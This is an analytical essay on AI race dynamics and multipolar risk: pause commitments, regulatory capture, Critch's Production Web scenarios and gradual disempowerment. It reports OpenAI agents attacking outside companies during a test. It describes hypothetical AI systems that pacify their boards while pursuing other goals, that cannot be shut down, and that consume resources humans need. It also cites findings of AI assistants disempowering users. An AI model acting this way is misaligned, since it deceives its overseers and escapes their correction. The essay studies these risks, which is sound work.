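*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. A developer that keeps such a commitment is in the same position as A when the law applies only to A. The race model therefore predicts that companies will abandon these promises once keeping them becomes a serious disadvantage. It does not explain why a company would make such a promise when it could see its rivals, or show whether the company should have kept it.

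In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The argument is structural, because no single company can build this capacity and it would be needed whichever company was in the lead.

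In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies during a test. Amodei argued against treating the attack as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

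The essay sorts its remedies by who can carry them out. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of continuous access an employee has. Common safety standards and limits on speed would need the whole industry to take part, and some forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult. Governments would have to be involved in the last step, coordination with authoritarian states.

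In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Their response is weaker evidence of goodwill than it looks, because even a developer that intends to rush has reason to praise waiting. In the two-developer example, such a developer earns 60 if its rival waits and 36 if its rival also rushes. Support for a law that binds the speaker's own company is more informative, though even a purely selfish developer would prefer a rule that binds everyone to a race in which everyone rushes.

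On 18 November, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of racing to build the technology it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The non-profit Center for AI Safety led the effort. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, count more than 1,000 signatories and report that the share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion.

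These accusations are about an actor. The statement's preamble acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company and profiting from that reputation. An analyst could check the accusations against the company's successive pledges and what it told investors. The race model is of little help in judging them, since a company can be under real pressure and still mislead people about how it is responding.

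In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would bar a much more capable new model from helping to improve future models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic itself would wait 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes this shorter wait to the pressure to keep pace and satisfy investors. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and said it had used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

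If we take Amodei at his word, the difference between 14 days and 60 roughly measures how much competition reduces caution. The statistician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, does not accept competition as an excuse. He calculates that even if an AI nobody could stop were six model generations away, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay its arrival by only 84 days.

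### Companies that write their own rules

Critics of Amodei's proposals suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gets laws or regulators to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks why the company currently winning should design the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but does not want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals have had an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

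An actor that lobbies can change the structure that other actors work in. Uber's test programme operated under rules that Arizona had written, and most shops cannot alter competition law, but a large AI developer can help draft the law that will govern it and its rivals. Anthropic helped draft a bill that leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. It would also have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing.

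The suspicion is easier to assess one provision at a time. A waiting period restrains whoever has the most capable new model and lets followers catch up, so a leading company that wanted only to protect its position would be unlikely to propose one. Overriding state laws, by contrast, relieves every frontier developer of obligations and in itself gives the public nothing. A company that has just raised $81 billion could probably afford compulsory outside evaluators more easily than a smaller competitor could. Amodei may sincerely want all these measures, but a legislator can judge each one by its effects without deciding whether he does.

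### "If we stop, others will continue"

Developers who say they fear AI often defend building it on the ground that stopping would achieve nothing. Set out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If one developer stops, at least one other will continue.
2. The others will reach the same capabilities almost as soon.
3. They will be no more careful than the developer that stopped.
4. No rival or government will slow down because one developer has stopped.
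5. So one developer's stopping will not make a disaster less likely.
6. Nobody has a duty to make a costly sacrifice that achieves nothing.

If some developers stopped, somebody else would very likely continue, at least for a while. How soon they would catch up depends on who stops. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. On that estimate, if Anthropic alone stopped, a rival would reach the same level within weeks.

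The American companies have a larger lead as a group than any one of them has alone. In the discussion under *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), another LessWrong user compared scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 when it came out on 23 October, and an American model had first passed that score on 23 April. If all the leading American developers stopped together, a Chinese developer would catch up in about six months. Abu Baker concludes that they could slow down for a month without losing the lead. One company is therefore much more replaceable than the group. Both estimates are rough, since companies may have unreleased models that the index does not cover.

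They also assume that rivals would keep up their present speed. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's progress spurs its rivals to move faster, stopping would slow them down somewhat and so gain more time than the size of its lead suggests.

The argument for staying in the race depends mainly on the claim that rivals would be less careful. The blogger Scott Alexander defended staying in the race in *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). According to a reply by Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander prefers a global pause but expects it to fail, and thinks much of the remaining hope lies with companies that take alignment seriously. On this view, if those companies stop, they give up their chance to build the first dangerous AI more carefully than others would. In a later reply, quoted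 by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander's second choice is for the most safety-minded companies to arrange a pause among themselves.

This plan needs a lead long enough for the safety work, and on CA23's estimate Anthropic's would be less than a month. Racing also leaves less time for safety work before that point. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as the level of capability developers can handle safely (their "safety range") stays above the level they have reached. Developers who race spend less time at each level, so they can learn less about safety there. A careful company that speeds up the whole race could therefore finish first and still be less prepared than a slower one would have been.

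Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that every side believes it is the careful one. He wants each party to act in a way that would make the world better if everyone did the same. In the two-developer example, that means comparing both waiting with both rushing, and waiting is better by 54 to 36. One reply is that A's decision to wait does not make B wait, and A gets only 12 if it waits while B rushes.

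The replaceability argument is weakest in assuming that B would rush anyway, because this treats a rival's conduct as fixed. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a pause that a company would end if others did not follow. During the pause, its researchers would work on alignment and on products. The company would risk some of its lead without giving up the race for good, and it would find out what its rivals do. Irving concedes that companies would have to decide whether to resume using ambiguous evidence about other companies' intentions, which is not how they usually make decisions.

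Some evidence suggests that restraint spreads. Players in the race experiment responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Anthropic promised access for outside evaluators before anyone required it, and Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later advocated similar steps for the whole industry. But giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping, and the government might have adopted the idea without Anthropic's example. Anthropic's 14-day wait was less than a week old in early December, too recent to show whether others would copy it.

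In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) applies the idea to countries. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. It therefore wants to pause research first, partly to show China that the intention is serious, and then negotiate. If the negotiations failed, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

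A developer may be wrong to continue even if stopping would change nothing. Häggström holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it. Nate Soares, who writes on LessWrong as So8res (2026), is less absolute in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because one would build it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who does so takes on an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to. If Soares is right, a developer that blames the race owes the public an effort to end it, and outsiders can check its lobbying, spending and public statements to see whether it is making one.

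### Competing on safety

Companies sometimes gain from taking precautions, which the race model treats purely as a handicap. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" that works largely through recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He describes a similar effect with customers and the press. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed but still believes the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

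This testimony includes no figures, and much of it comes from the person who gains most if people believe it. The mechanism is plausible, though. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers that lose their whole market if they are caught ignoring safety. In the two-developer example, suppose a developer that rushes while the other waits gets nothing if it is caught. If the chance of being caught is above 10 per cent, it expects less than 54 points and does better to wait.

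Developers gain reputation only from precautions that outsiders can observe, and customers pay most readily for those that protect them. A bank choosing a chatbot will care whether it gives wrong advice about loans. The bank has much less reason to pay extra because the developer waited 60 days before letting a new model work on the next one, since the bank would bear only a tiny share of any disaster. Competition is therefore likely to improve some kinds of safety and erode others, including those at issue in the pacing debate.

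### Excusing a firm and blaming one

A company that cites competition to explain its conduct often contributes to that competition. Anthropic's models put pressure on OpenAI, and its record share sale brought in investors who expect growth. In September, Karpf pointed out that the company was calling for restraint while preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Each of these choices made it harder for every developer, including Anthropic, to slow down. If an analysis treats "competitive pressure" as an outside force and doesn't ask who creates it, every company can present itself as a victim of the others.

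Blaming one company has drawbacks. If the November statement persuaded engineers and customers to leave Anthropic, many would presumably go to OpenAI or Google, which are in the same race. The statement might also teach companies that it is safer to promise nothing, because a developer that never claimed to be safe cannot be accused of hypocrisy. But a Race to the Top works only if a company loses something when it breaks its promises. Without critics who compare promises with conduct, companies could earn a reputation for safety as much through advertising as through caution.

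The signatories' complaint can therefore be fair even though their target is replaceable. Amodei can also be right to want a rule for everyone, despite his interest in its wording. What Anthropic does next will help show whether competition is what keeps its wait at 14 days. If it is, Anthropic would lengthen the wait once rivals adopted one too. If Anthropic kept the wait at 14 days after rivals had matched it, or lobbied to weaken a 60-day rule that bound them all, competition would no longer explain its conduct.

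## The Production Web scenario and the dispute over it

The race model ends once a team has built the first very powerful AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay published on LessWrong, the AI researcher Critch (2021) considers what competition could do after that in a "multipolar" economy, where many companies use capable AI and none of them dominates. In the essay's main story, humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI system is the cause. Several alignment researchers replied in the comments, and much of their exchange with Critch is about whether this could happen if each AI system did what its owner wanted.

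### One ending, four versions

In the first version, software companies build "management assistants", which study a firm's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct staff in their place, and firms that do not automate begin to fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so those in materials, property, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another. These firms and new factories whose robots can build almost anything form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside companies. One firm develops a version of the software that does engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

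People benefit from this at first, because goods become plentiful and very cheap. Banks are too slow for the automated companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave regulators no paper trail to audit. Company boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or "merely appeasing" it. Nobody can make a legal case against the companies, because American antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time people agree that the companies' aims threaten human survival, nobody can shut the facilities down, because they are too well defended and people depend on them too much. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

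Critch then retells the story with different parties carrying out the steps.

| Version | What companies automate first | What banks do | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Fall behind, and lose the companies' business | Lose track of what the companies are doing |
| 1b | Software engineering | Same as 1a | Same as 1a |
| 1c | Management | Some automate themselves and keep up | Demand detailed reports, then loosen their rules to attract business |
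| 1d | Negotiation | Play no part | Worry, but act too slowly because the public is delighted |

Version 1d spans little more than a year. A fictional company launches a digital currency and, to get people trading in it, gives away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that arrange deals between businesses and take a cut. Five are running by day 30, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. One makes a fortune on the stock market and uses robots to build free houses, so hardly anyone wants to stop it. By the end of the first year it is building 100,000 houses a day. In the second year, three DAOs begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

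The main steps stay the same throughout. Companies automate because those that don't automate fall behind, people lose the ability to understand or stop what the companies do, and the companies end up consuming what people need to live.

Critch wrote all four versions, so their shared ending is an assumption and not a finding. The versions differ in who does what and when, which Critch thinks matters little. In all of them, competition is fierce and the AI systems end up pursuing something other than their owners' interests. Critics later questioned both points. One later reviewer, who considered the essay among the most important on AI risk, was unconvinced by its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. The reviewer objected that big companies can stay inefficient for years and that customers can object to being served by machines.

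### A walk to a restaurant

A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a process that tends to play out regardless of which agents, such as people, companies or AI systems, carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is at the front chooses the path and the others follow, and they may change places several times on the way.

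Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company may not stop a dangerous process, and may even be harder than changing the arrangement that all of them work in. Similarly, someone who wants to keep one person away from a restaurant may find it easier to talk that person's whole group out of going than to persuade that person alone.

The comparison is imperfect, because the walkers have all agreed to go to the restaurant, while nobody in the Production Web wants humanity to die out. Critch argues that a control loop, rather than a shared plan, keeps the process on course. In this case the loop is competitive pressure to produce. Companies that produce faster take business from slower ones, so whichever of engineering and management is automated first, there is still pressure to automate the other. Critch credits Zwetsloot and Dafoe with a similar structural perspective,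 but thinks they paid too little attention to the loops that make such processes persist.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that it applies where the relation between roles, such as producer and consumer, explains more than the conduct of particular firms. An analyst would therefore ask whether the market has monopolies, unions and effective regulators. Gilbert thought that market failures of this kind might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

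These processes can also be military and fast. In another of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. One country's system malfunctions, starting a war that kills everyone. In one version, software retaliates automatically, and in the other, human officers follow their public instructions to retaliate. More reliable detectors would make this war less likely, but so would an arrangement that did not rely on threats of annihilation. Such processes can also be beneficial. Critch endorses a proposal for organisations to compete at developing regulatory solutions to AI risks, because that competition could keep protecting society whoever took part.

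Critch writes that people could explain the Production Web in two ways if it came about. In the agent-focused account, many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part but none mainly responsible. This suggests ensuring that they all have strong enough preferences against pushing people aside or wiping them out. In the agent-agnostic account, competitive pressure gradually excluded people from controlling the world and then from existing. This suggests reducing the pressure to a tolerable level and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch regards the accounts as compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the same body, and considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary.

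The agent-focused remedy, like the second, would probably need a rule that applies to every company, because a single company that gave its software a strong concern for human survival might lose ground to the others. The second remedy is unfinished, since Critch says that researchers have not yet worked out how much competitive pressure would be tolerable in any particular industry.

### Foxes, rabbits and a cracked flask

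Philosophers were discussing explanations of this kind long before Critch's essay. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel gives the example of a fox that eats a rabbit. One explanation is that the rabbit strayed too close to that particular fox, and another is that there were many foxes in the area. The rabbit's path explains why this fox ate it that afternoon, but does much less to explain why the rabbit died at all, because on a different path it would probably have met a different fox. The number of foxes is therefore the more useful explanation for anyone who wants to save rabbits.

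Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit called this "program explanation" in a 1990 article. If someone boils water in a sealed flask and the glass cracks, some particular molecules struck the glass hard enough to break it. The water's temperature did not strike the glass, but it made it almost certain that some molecules would strike hard enough, much as a computer program ensures a result that the electronics produce. From the temperature, we can therefore see that the flask would have cracked even if those particular molecules had missed, which would not be obvious from a complete record of the molecules' movements.

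A history of the Production Web that listed which firm automated which job would be like the record of the molecules. It could explain why people lost control of the economy in the order they did, whereas Critch's claim about competitive pressure is meant to explain why they would have lost control one way or another.

Such an explanation is only as good as the evidence that the other routes existed. Ecologists can compare areas with many foxes and few, and anyone can repeat an experiment by heating a second flask. Nobody can rerun an economy, and the one in the Production Web scenario is hypothetical.

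The social theorist Jon Elster set a stricter requirement, that an explanation should show the mechanism connecting the cause to the effect. He criticised the habit, common among Marxists, of explaining an institution by its benefit to capitalism without showing how that benefit caused the institution to arise or persist. As a methodological individualist, Elster also wanted the mechanism to be described in terms of individual people. Jackson and Pettit accept that molecules or people produce the effect, but think a higher-level explanation can be informative without tracing how they do so.

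Critch partly meets Elster's demand, because the control loop is a mechanism. Companies that automate win business from those that do not. This explains why automation spreads, but not how a company whose directors want to benefit its shareholders ends up destroying the farmland that feeds those shareholders. Most of the argument in the comments is about this missing step.

### Whether the machines were aligned

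Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought the stories described ordinary misalignment, because the management assistants and DAOs in them do not serve the goals of their own users and owners. If so, making each AI system do what its owner wants would prevent the catastrophe. Kosoy accepted that having many AI systems could create extra problems. For instance, systems that each served a different user might still end up in a tragedy of the commons, and carefully designed systems might have to compete with unaligned ones already in use. But Kosoy did not see these problems in the stories.

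Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked why a company would maximise production if its software were aligned with its shareholders, and why an aligned chief executive would not sit down with the board and explain where things were heading. The machines in the story keep themselves supplied with electricity and factories. He would expect aligned machines to put the same effort into securing food and oxygen for people if these were running out.

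Critch replied with a more detailed account of how the change might happen. At first, an automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to stop holding them. The software may warn that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they accept this. Each board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle. The situation has the same structure as the game of the two AI developers, with board meetings in place of safety tests. Antitrust law would do harm here by discouraging companies from agreeing to be more careful.

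Christiano doubted that such software was aligned. He thought a system that keeps the directors happy with each decision while moving further from what they really want is a clear case of misalignment.

The dispute is partly about the word "alignment". Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding a high score up to a perfect one, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That arithmetic applies if a million separate things all have to go right, and Critch did not show that the economy works like that. Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he thought the systems in the story were very misaligned by any measure, because they could do much better for their owners, knew it and did not care.

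Another commenter pointed out that the dispute also depends on how much work it takes to check an automated chief executive. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, the software would start out only slightly misaligned, and competition would cause most of the harm by making even that check seem too expensive. If a check took a large share of the work that went into training the software, the failure would look much more like the one Christiano described. The answer may change as AI systems become more capable and harder to check.

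Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor whose shares they also own. This gives Critch's account some support, because software could faithfully pursue a company's official goal and still harm the company's owners. But owners today can usually replace the management, which they cannot do by the end of the story.

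### Would governments let it happen?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who also writes on AI risk, made the broadest version of the alignment objection. He thought it would be very hard to get the Production Web without an extreme failure to align individual systems, in governments as well as companies. He argued that a few powers control most of the world economy, and that they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than their own extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that unregulated automation was going to kill them and everyone else. A handful of governments could then force a slowdown, and would have a selfish motive to do so. Shulman compared this to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders fear for their own lives, and contrasted it with climate policy, where they are asked to make sacrifices for the world as a whole.

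He accepted that competition matters, because it is the main reason people would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. He thought it possible but unlikely that the United States and China would knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers. His argument would weaken if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it.

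Critch replied with rough odds. He gave a chance of 10 per cent or more that two or more cultures would race each other into giving up control of their technology, ending in an unintended human extinction this century. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at around 3 per cent at most. He gave no calculation for either figure.

Another commenter offered Shulman a possible counterexample, based on the war story. Two governments hand military decisions to AI systems that are mostly aligned but bad at bargaining. The systems sincerely advise making automatic threats, the leaders agree, and a crisis triggers the threats. Everyone involved tries to do what is best for their side. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely to systems so incompetent, and expected any AI powerful enough for the job to forecast the risk. The commenter answered that leaders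 might see the systems outperform people at many other tasks and wrongly assume they would be good at this one too.

That mistake is believable and does not require any system to have bad aims, but it is a mistake about competence, which testing might reveal. It supports Critch's general point that well-meaning systems can produce a disaster together more than it supports the Production Web, where events usually unfold over years and advisers would have many chances to warn people.

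Other readers wondered why the automated chief executives would not negotiate a way out. If these systems were capable and mostly aligned, they would see the danger, and each could propose an agreement to its board and then to its competitors. Kosoy added that people could ask aligned systems to design more cooperative ones. Another commenter imagined two systems that give 90 per cent of their weight to human values and 10 per cent to controlling resources. The commenter said that, in principle, the only equilibrium between them could be ruthless competition that makes the Earth uninhabitable, but thought that systems so bad at bargaining would probably be worse at acquiring resources.

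### Saving 95 per cent instead of 99

Christiano also argued that companies gain very little by ignoring human values, so competition would take a very long time to eliminate companies that do respect them. In an advanced economy, keeping people safe and comfortable would cost only a small fraction of total output. Owners who spent that much on people could invest nearly as much as owners who spent nothing on them.

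Christiano illustrated this with an example in which the average owner saves 99 per cent and one owner saves only 95 per cent. He wrote that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the lower saver's share of it would have fallen by about half. He did not show his working, and on the simplest assumption the fall is smaller.

Assume that everyone earns the same return and that each owner's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved. While the average owner's wealth grows by a factor of G, the wealth of an owner who saves a share s grows by:

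G^(s/0.99)

With G = 10,000 and s = 0.95, the exponent is about 0.96 and the lower saver's wealth grows about 6,900-fold. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.69, so this owner's share of the economy falls by about 31 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other saving rates.

| Share of income saved | Growth in the owner's wealth | Share of the economy kept, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% |
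| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 75% | 1,070-fold | 11% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |
| 25% | 10-fold | 0.1% |

The correction helps Christiano's argument, but the rest of the table shows how much the result depends on the cost of looking after people. An owner who kept saving 25 per cent, which Christiano gave as the world's current savings rate, would become ten times richer but lose almost all relative influence.

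The result also depends on what people save a share of. Suppose the lower saver consumed 5 per cent of its wealth each year, while the others consumed 1 per cent and their wealth grew by 10 per cent a year. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the lower saver's share would have fallen by 98 per cent, although its wealth would have grown about 186-fold. Christiano has good reason to prefer the gentler assumption, since the cost of keeping people alive would not rise in proportion to the economy's wealth.

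Whether a small share is dangerous depends on whether property is secure. People who own a thousandth of an enormous economy can live very well if others respect their ownership, but their wealth may not protect them if others can take it by force. Christiano thought such competition would most obviously cause harm through insecure property rights or through war between groups that saved at different rates. Taxes could more than offset what low savers lose in his example, because they usually transfer much more than that from high savers to low savers.

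Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people would be tiny, but thought that ignoring human values might bring a larger advantage early on. He imagined two countries that both want to preserve human values. In one, people in business come to care only about efficiency and power, and this culture makes the country more productive. By the time that country threatens its rival, its leaders can no longer suppress the culture, and the rival allows a similar one to develop to keep up. Each step is too small to bring the leaders together to stop it. The AI systems serve the people who use them, but those people no longer care whether humanity survives.

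Christiano asked why the ruthless culture would win, when people who cared about human welfare could invest for the future too. Critch answered that those people could often gain influence most easily by investing in ruthless companies or copying them. These companies would also cooperate well with one another, because they wanted the same simple thing. Christiano objected that companies competing for profit do not share a goal in that sense. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese competitor would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would weed out the generous firm. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained by it.

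Christiano has the stronger argument here. A deal that benefits both monopolies is ordinary business, and it does not explain why companies that disregard people would be better at making such deals than companies that look after them. Investing in a ruthless company also doesn't in itself make the investor lose money, because the profits still belong to the shareholders. Critch's account works only if the owners lose control of what they own. His story of the missed board meetings is one way this could happen, but then the argument again depends on how well the software serves the board.

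### What remained unresolved

Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought that the story needed both a failure to align AI systems and a failure of people to coordinate, and that it would no longer be very plausible if either became much less severe. Critch agreed. The two failures are joined by "AND", like the branches of Stanton's fault tree for the Tempe crash, so an analyst can't choose between the remedies by asking which failure was the real cause.

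Critch and Christiano disagreed about where extra effort would do the most good. Critch expected large technology companies to work hard on alignment anyway, because they want their products to follow instructions. He therefore wanted more new researchers to study how AI-enabled companies and countries could bargain with and govern one another. Christiano answered that few people were working on alignment at the time, so each one could make a large difference. He added that many customers would be content with systems that only appeared to do a good job, so commercial incentives might not produce enough safety. Shah guessed that alignment was the better choice for technical researchers, but thought their interests mattered more. Critch warmly agreed with that point.

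A week after Critch's essay, Christiano published his own scenario, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. Shah found it very similar to Critch's, except that Christiano presented the catastrophe as a failure of alignment. One commenter thought the real difference was whether people could stay safe through constant vigilance. Critch's remedies suggest that good institutions and lower competitive pressure could keep imperfect systems in check. In Christiano's story, people try this kind of oversight, and it works for a while before failing catastrophically.

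Critch continued to expect trouble from the interaction of many systems. In a later discussion on LessWrong, he gave about a 50 per cent chance that such effects would cause human extinction some years after people had built individually "safe" AI. This estimate is hard to reconcile with his agreement that much better alignment would make the Production Web implausible, unless "safe" means only that each system is reliable enough for its owner. When someone asked how humanity could avoid this outcome, Critch said he had no success story. His best guess was a worldwide framework of rules or norms on the use of computing power, and he was not optimistic about it.

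*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, shifts the focus back to actors, sorting risks by whose actions lead to them, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. One category covers interactions among many AI systems that nobody anticipated, so the taxonomy can include harms that no single actor caused.

By October 2024, when he published *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch was calling the danger "industrial dehumanization". Companies would gradually automate enough industries to sustain an economy without people, and humanity would die out as a result. Critch assigned a 44 per cent probability to this happening between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. He described the 44 per cent as four-fifths of the total, which implies about 55 per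 cent overall. (Kulveit and colleagues have since argued more fully that institutions may stop serving people once they no longer need them.)

Critch's explanation now relied heavily on what particular people want. He expected extinction because a "significant but increasingly powerful fraction of humans" would be "okay with that". This develops his earlier answer to Christiano about the ruthless business culture and supplies some of the individual motives that Elster would have asked for. The claim is also easier to investigate, because researchers can ask how many people hold this attitude, whether they run important companies and whether their influence is growing.

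Critch's remedy is to protect industries that exist to care for people, such as healthcare, where he had chosen to work. Companies in these industries profit from keeping their customers alive, so they have a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive. He called the aim "regulatory capture on the part of humanity", borrowing the term that critics use against AI companies that help to write their own rules. These industries can lobby effectively only while they have money and political influence, so Critch also wants them to secure a good share of the gains from AI over the following five years. They should be able to keep that share for a long time if Christiano is right that caring for people costs a company very little, but those five years may be most of the time they have if Critch is right about the early advantage of companies that don't care.

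## Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Critch's plan to protect healthcare relies on an industry that needs living customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a similar idea to society as a whole. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well largely because these systems needed people to function, and that AI will remove this need little by little. They call the result "gradual disempowerment".

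Gradual disempowerment can end in extinction, as it does in the Production Web, but it need not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people might stay numerous and prosperous while losing their influence over civilisation's direction. It counts the loss as permanent only if they have no realistic means of regaining that influence, so heavy dependence on AI does not by itself make the loss permanent.

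### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently produce much of what people want, though neither perfectly nor fairly.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need their work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and thought, people lose that leverage, and their votes and purchases count for less too.
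4. These systems already reward some conduct that harms people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others more likely.
6. If they all drift together, people may become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and eventually perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A government that lets its workers fall ill collects less tax, so it has a reason to build hospitals whether or not its ministers are kind. But governments also pay pensions to people who will never work again. This does not refute the claim, since pensioners vote and have working relatives, and most workers expect to retire, but it shows how hard it is to separate need from affection, law and habit. In a later essay, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit writes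 that people's usefulness is "most of the reason" these systems serve them. The argument requires a claim that strong, because if usefulness were only one reason among several, the others might be enough to keep the systems serving people.

The table sets out the feedback loops behind the third, fourth and fifth claims.

| Loop | How it would work | Observed | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies that replace staff with AI undercut the rest, which then do the same, and people have less to spend | Companies automate some jobs | People's income falls so far that producers stop catering for them |
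| Culture | Users approve of AI that flatters or directs them, developers train on that approval, and users rely on AI more | Users' approval, and training based on it | Whole societies come to favour handing power to AI |
| State | Governments live on taxes from AI, have less reason to listen to workers, and share less with them | Some states live on oil instead of their citizens' work | Established democracies go the same way |
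| Economy and state | AI companies turn profits into political influence and win rules that raise their profits | AI companies lobby and help draft laws | Voters can no longer reverse this |

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured parts of the culture loop in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Two of the researchers belong to Kulveit's group. The study looked for exchanges that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not really their own, or with actions that went against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

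In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, partly because different people may have been giving the ratings. Users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers often train assistants with a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. One such model sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, although its training had stressed honesty and harmlessness.

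These results support two links in the loop, but they concern individuals. By the team's definition, a woman who understands her situation and acts on her values is not disempowered, even if her government ignores her. Measured disempowerment could therefore stay low throughout the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

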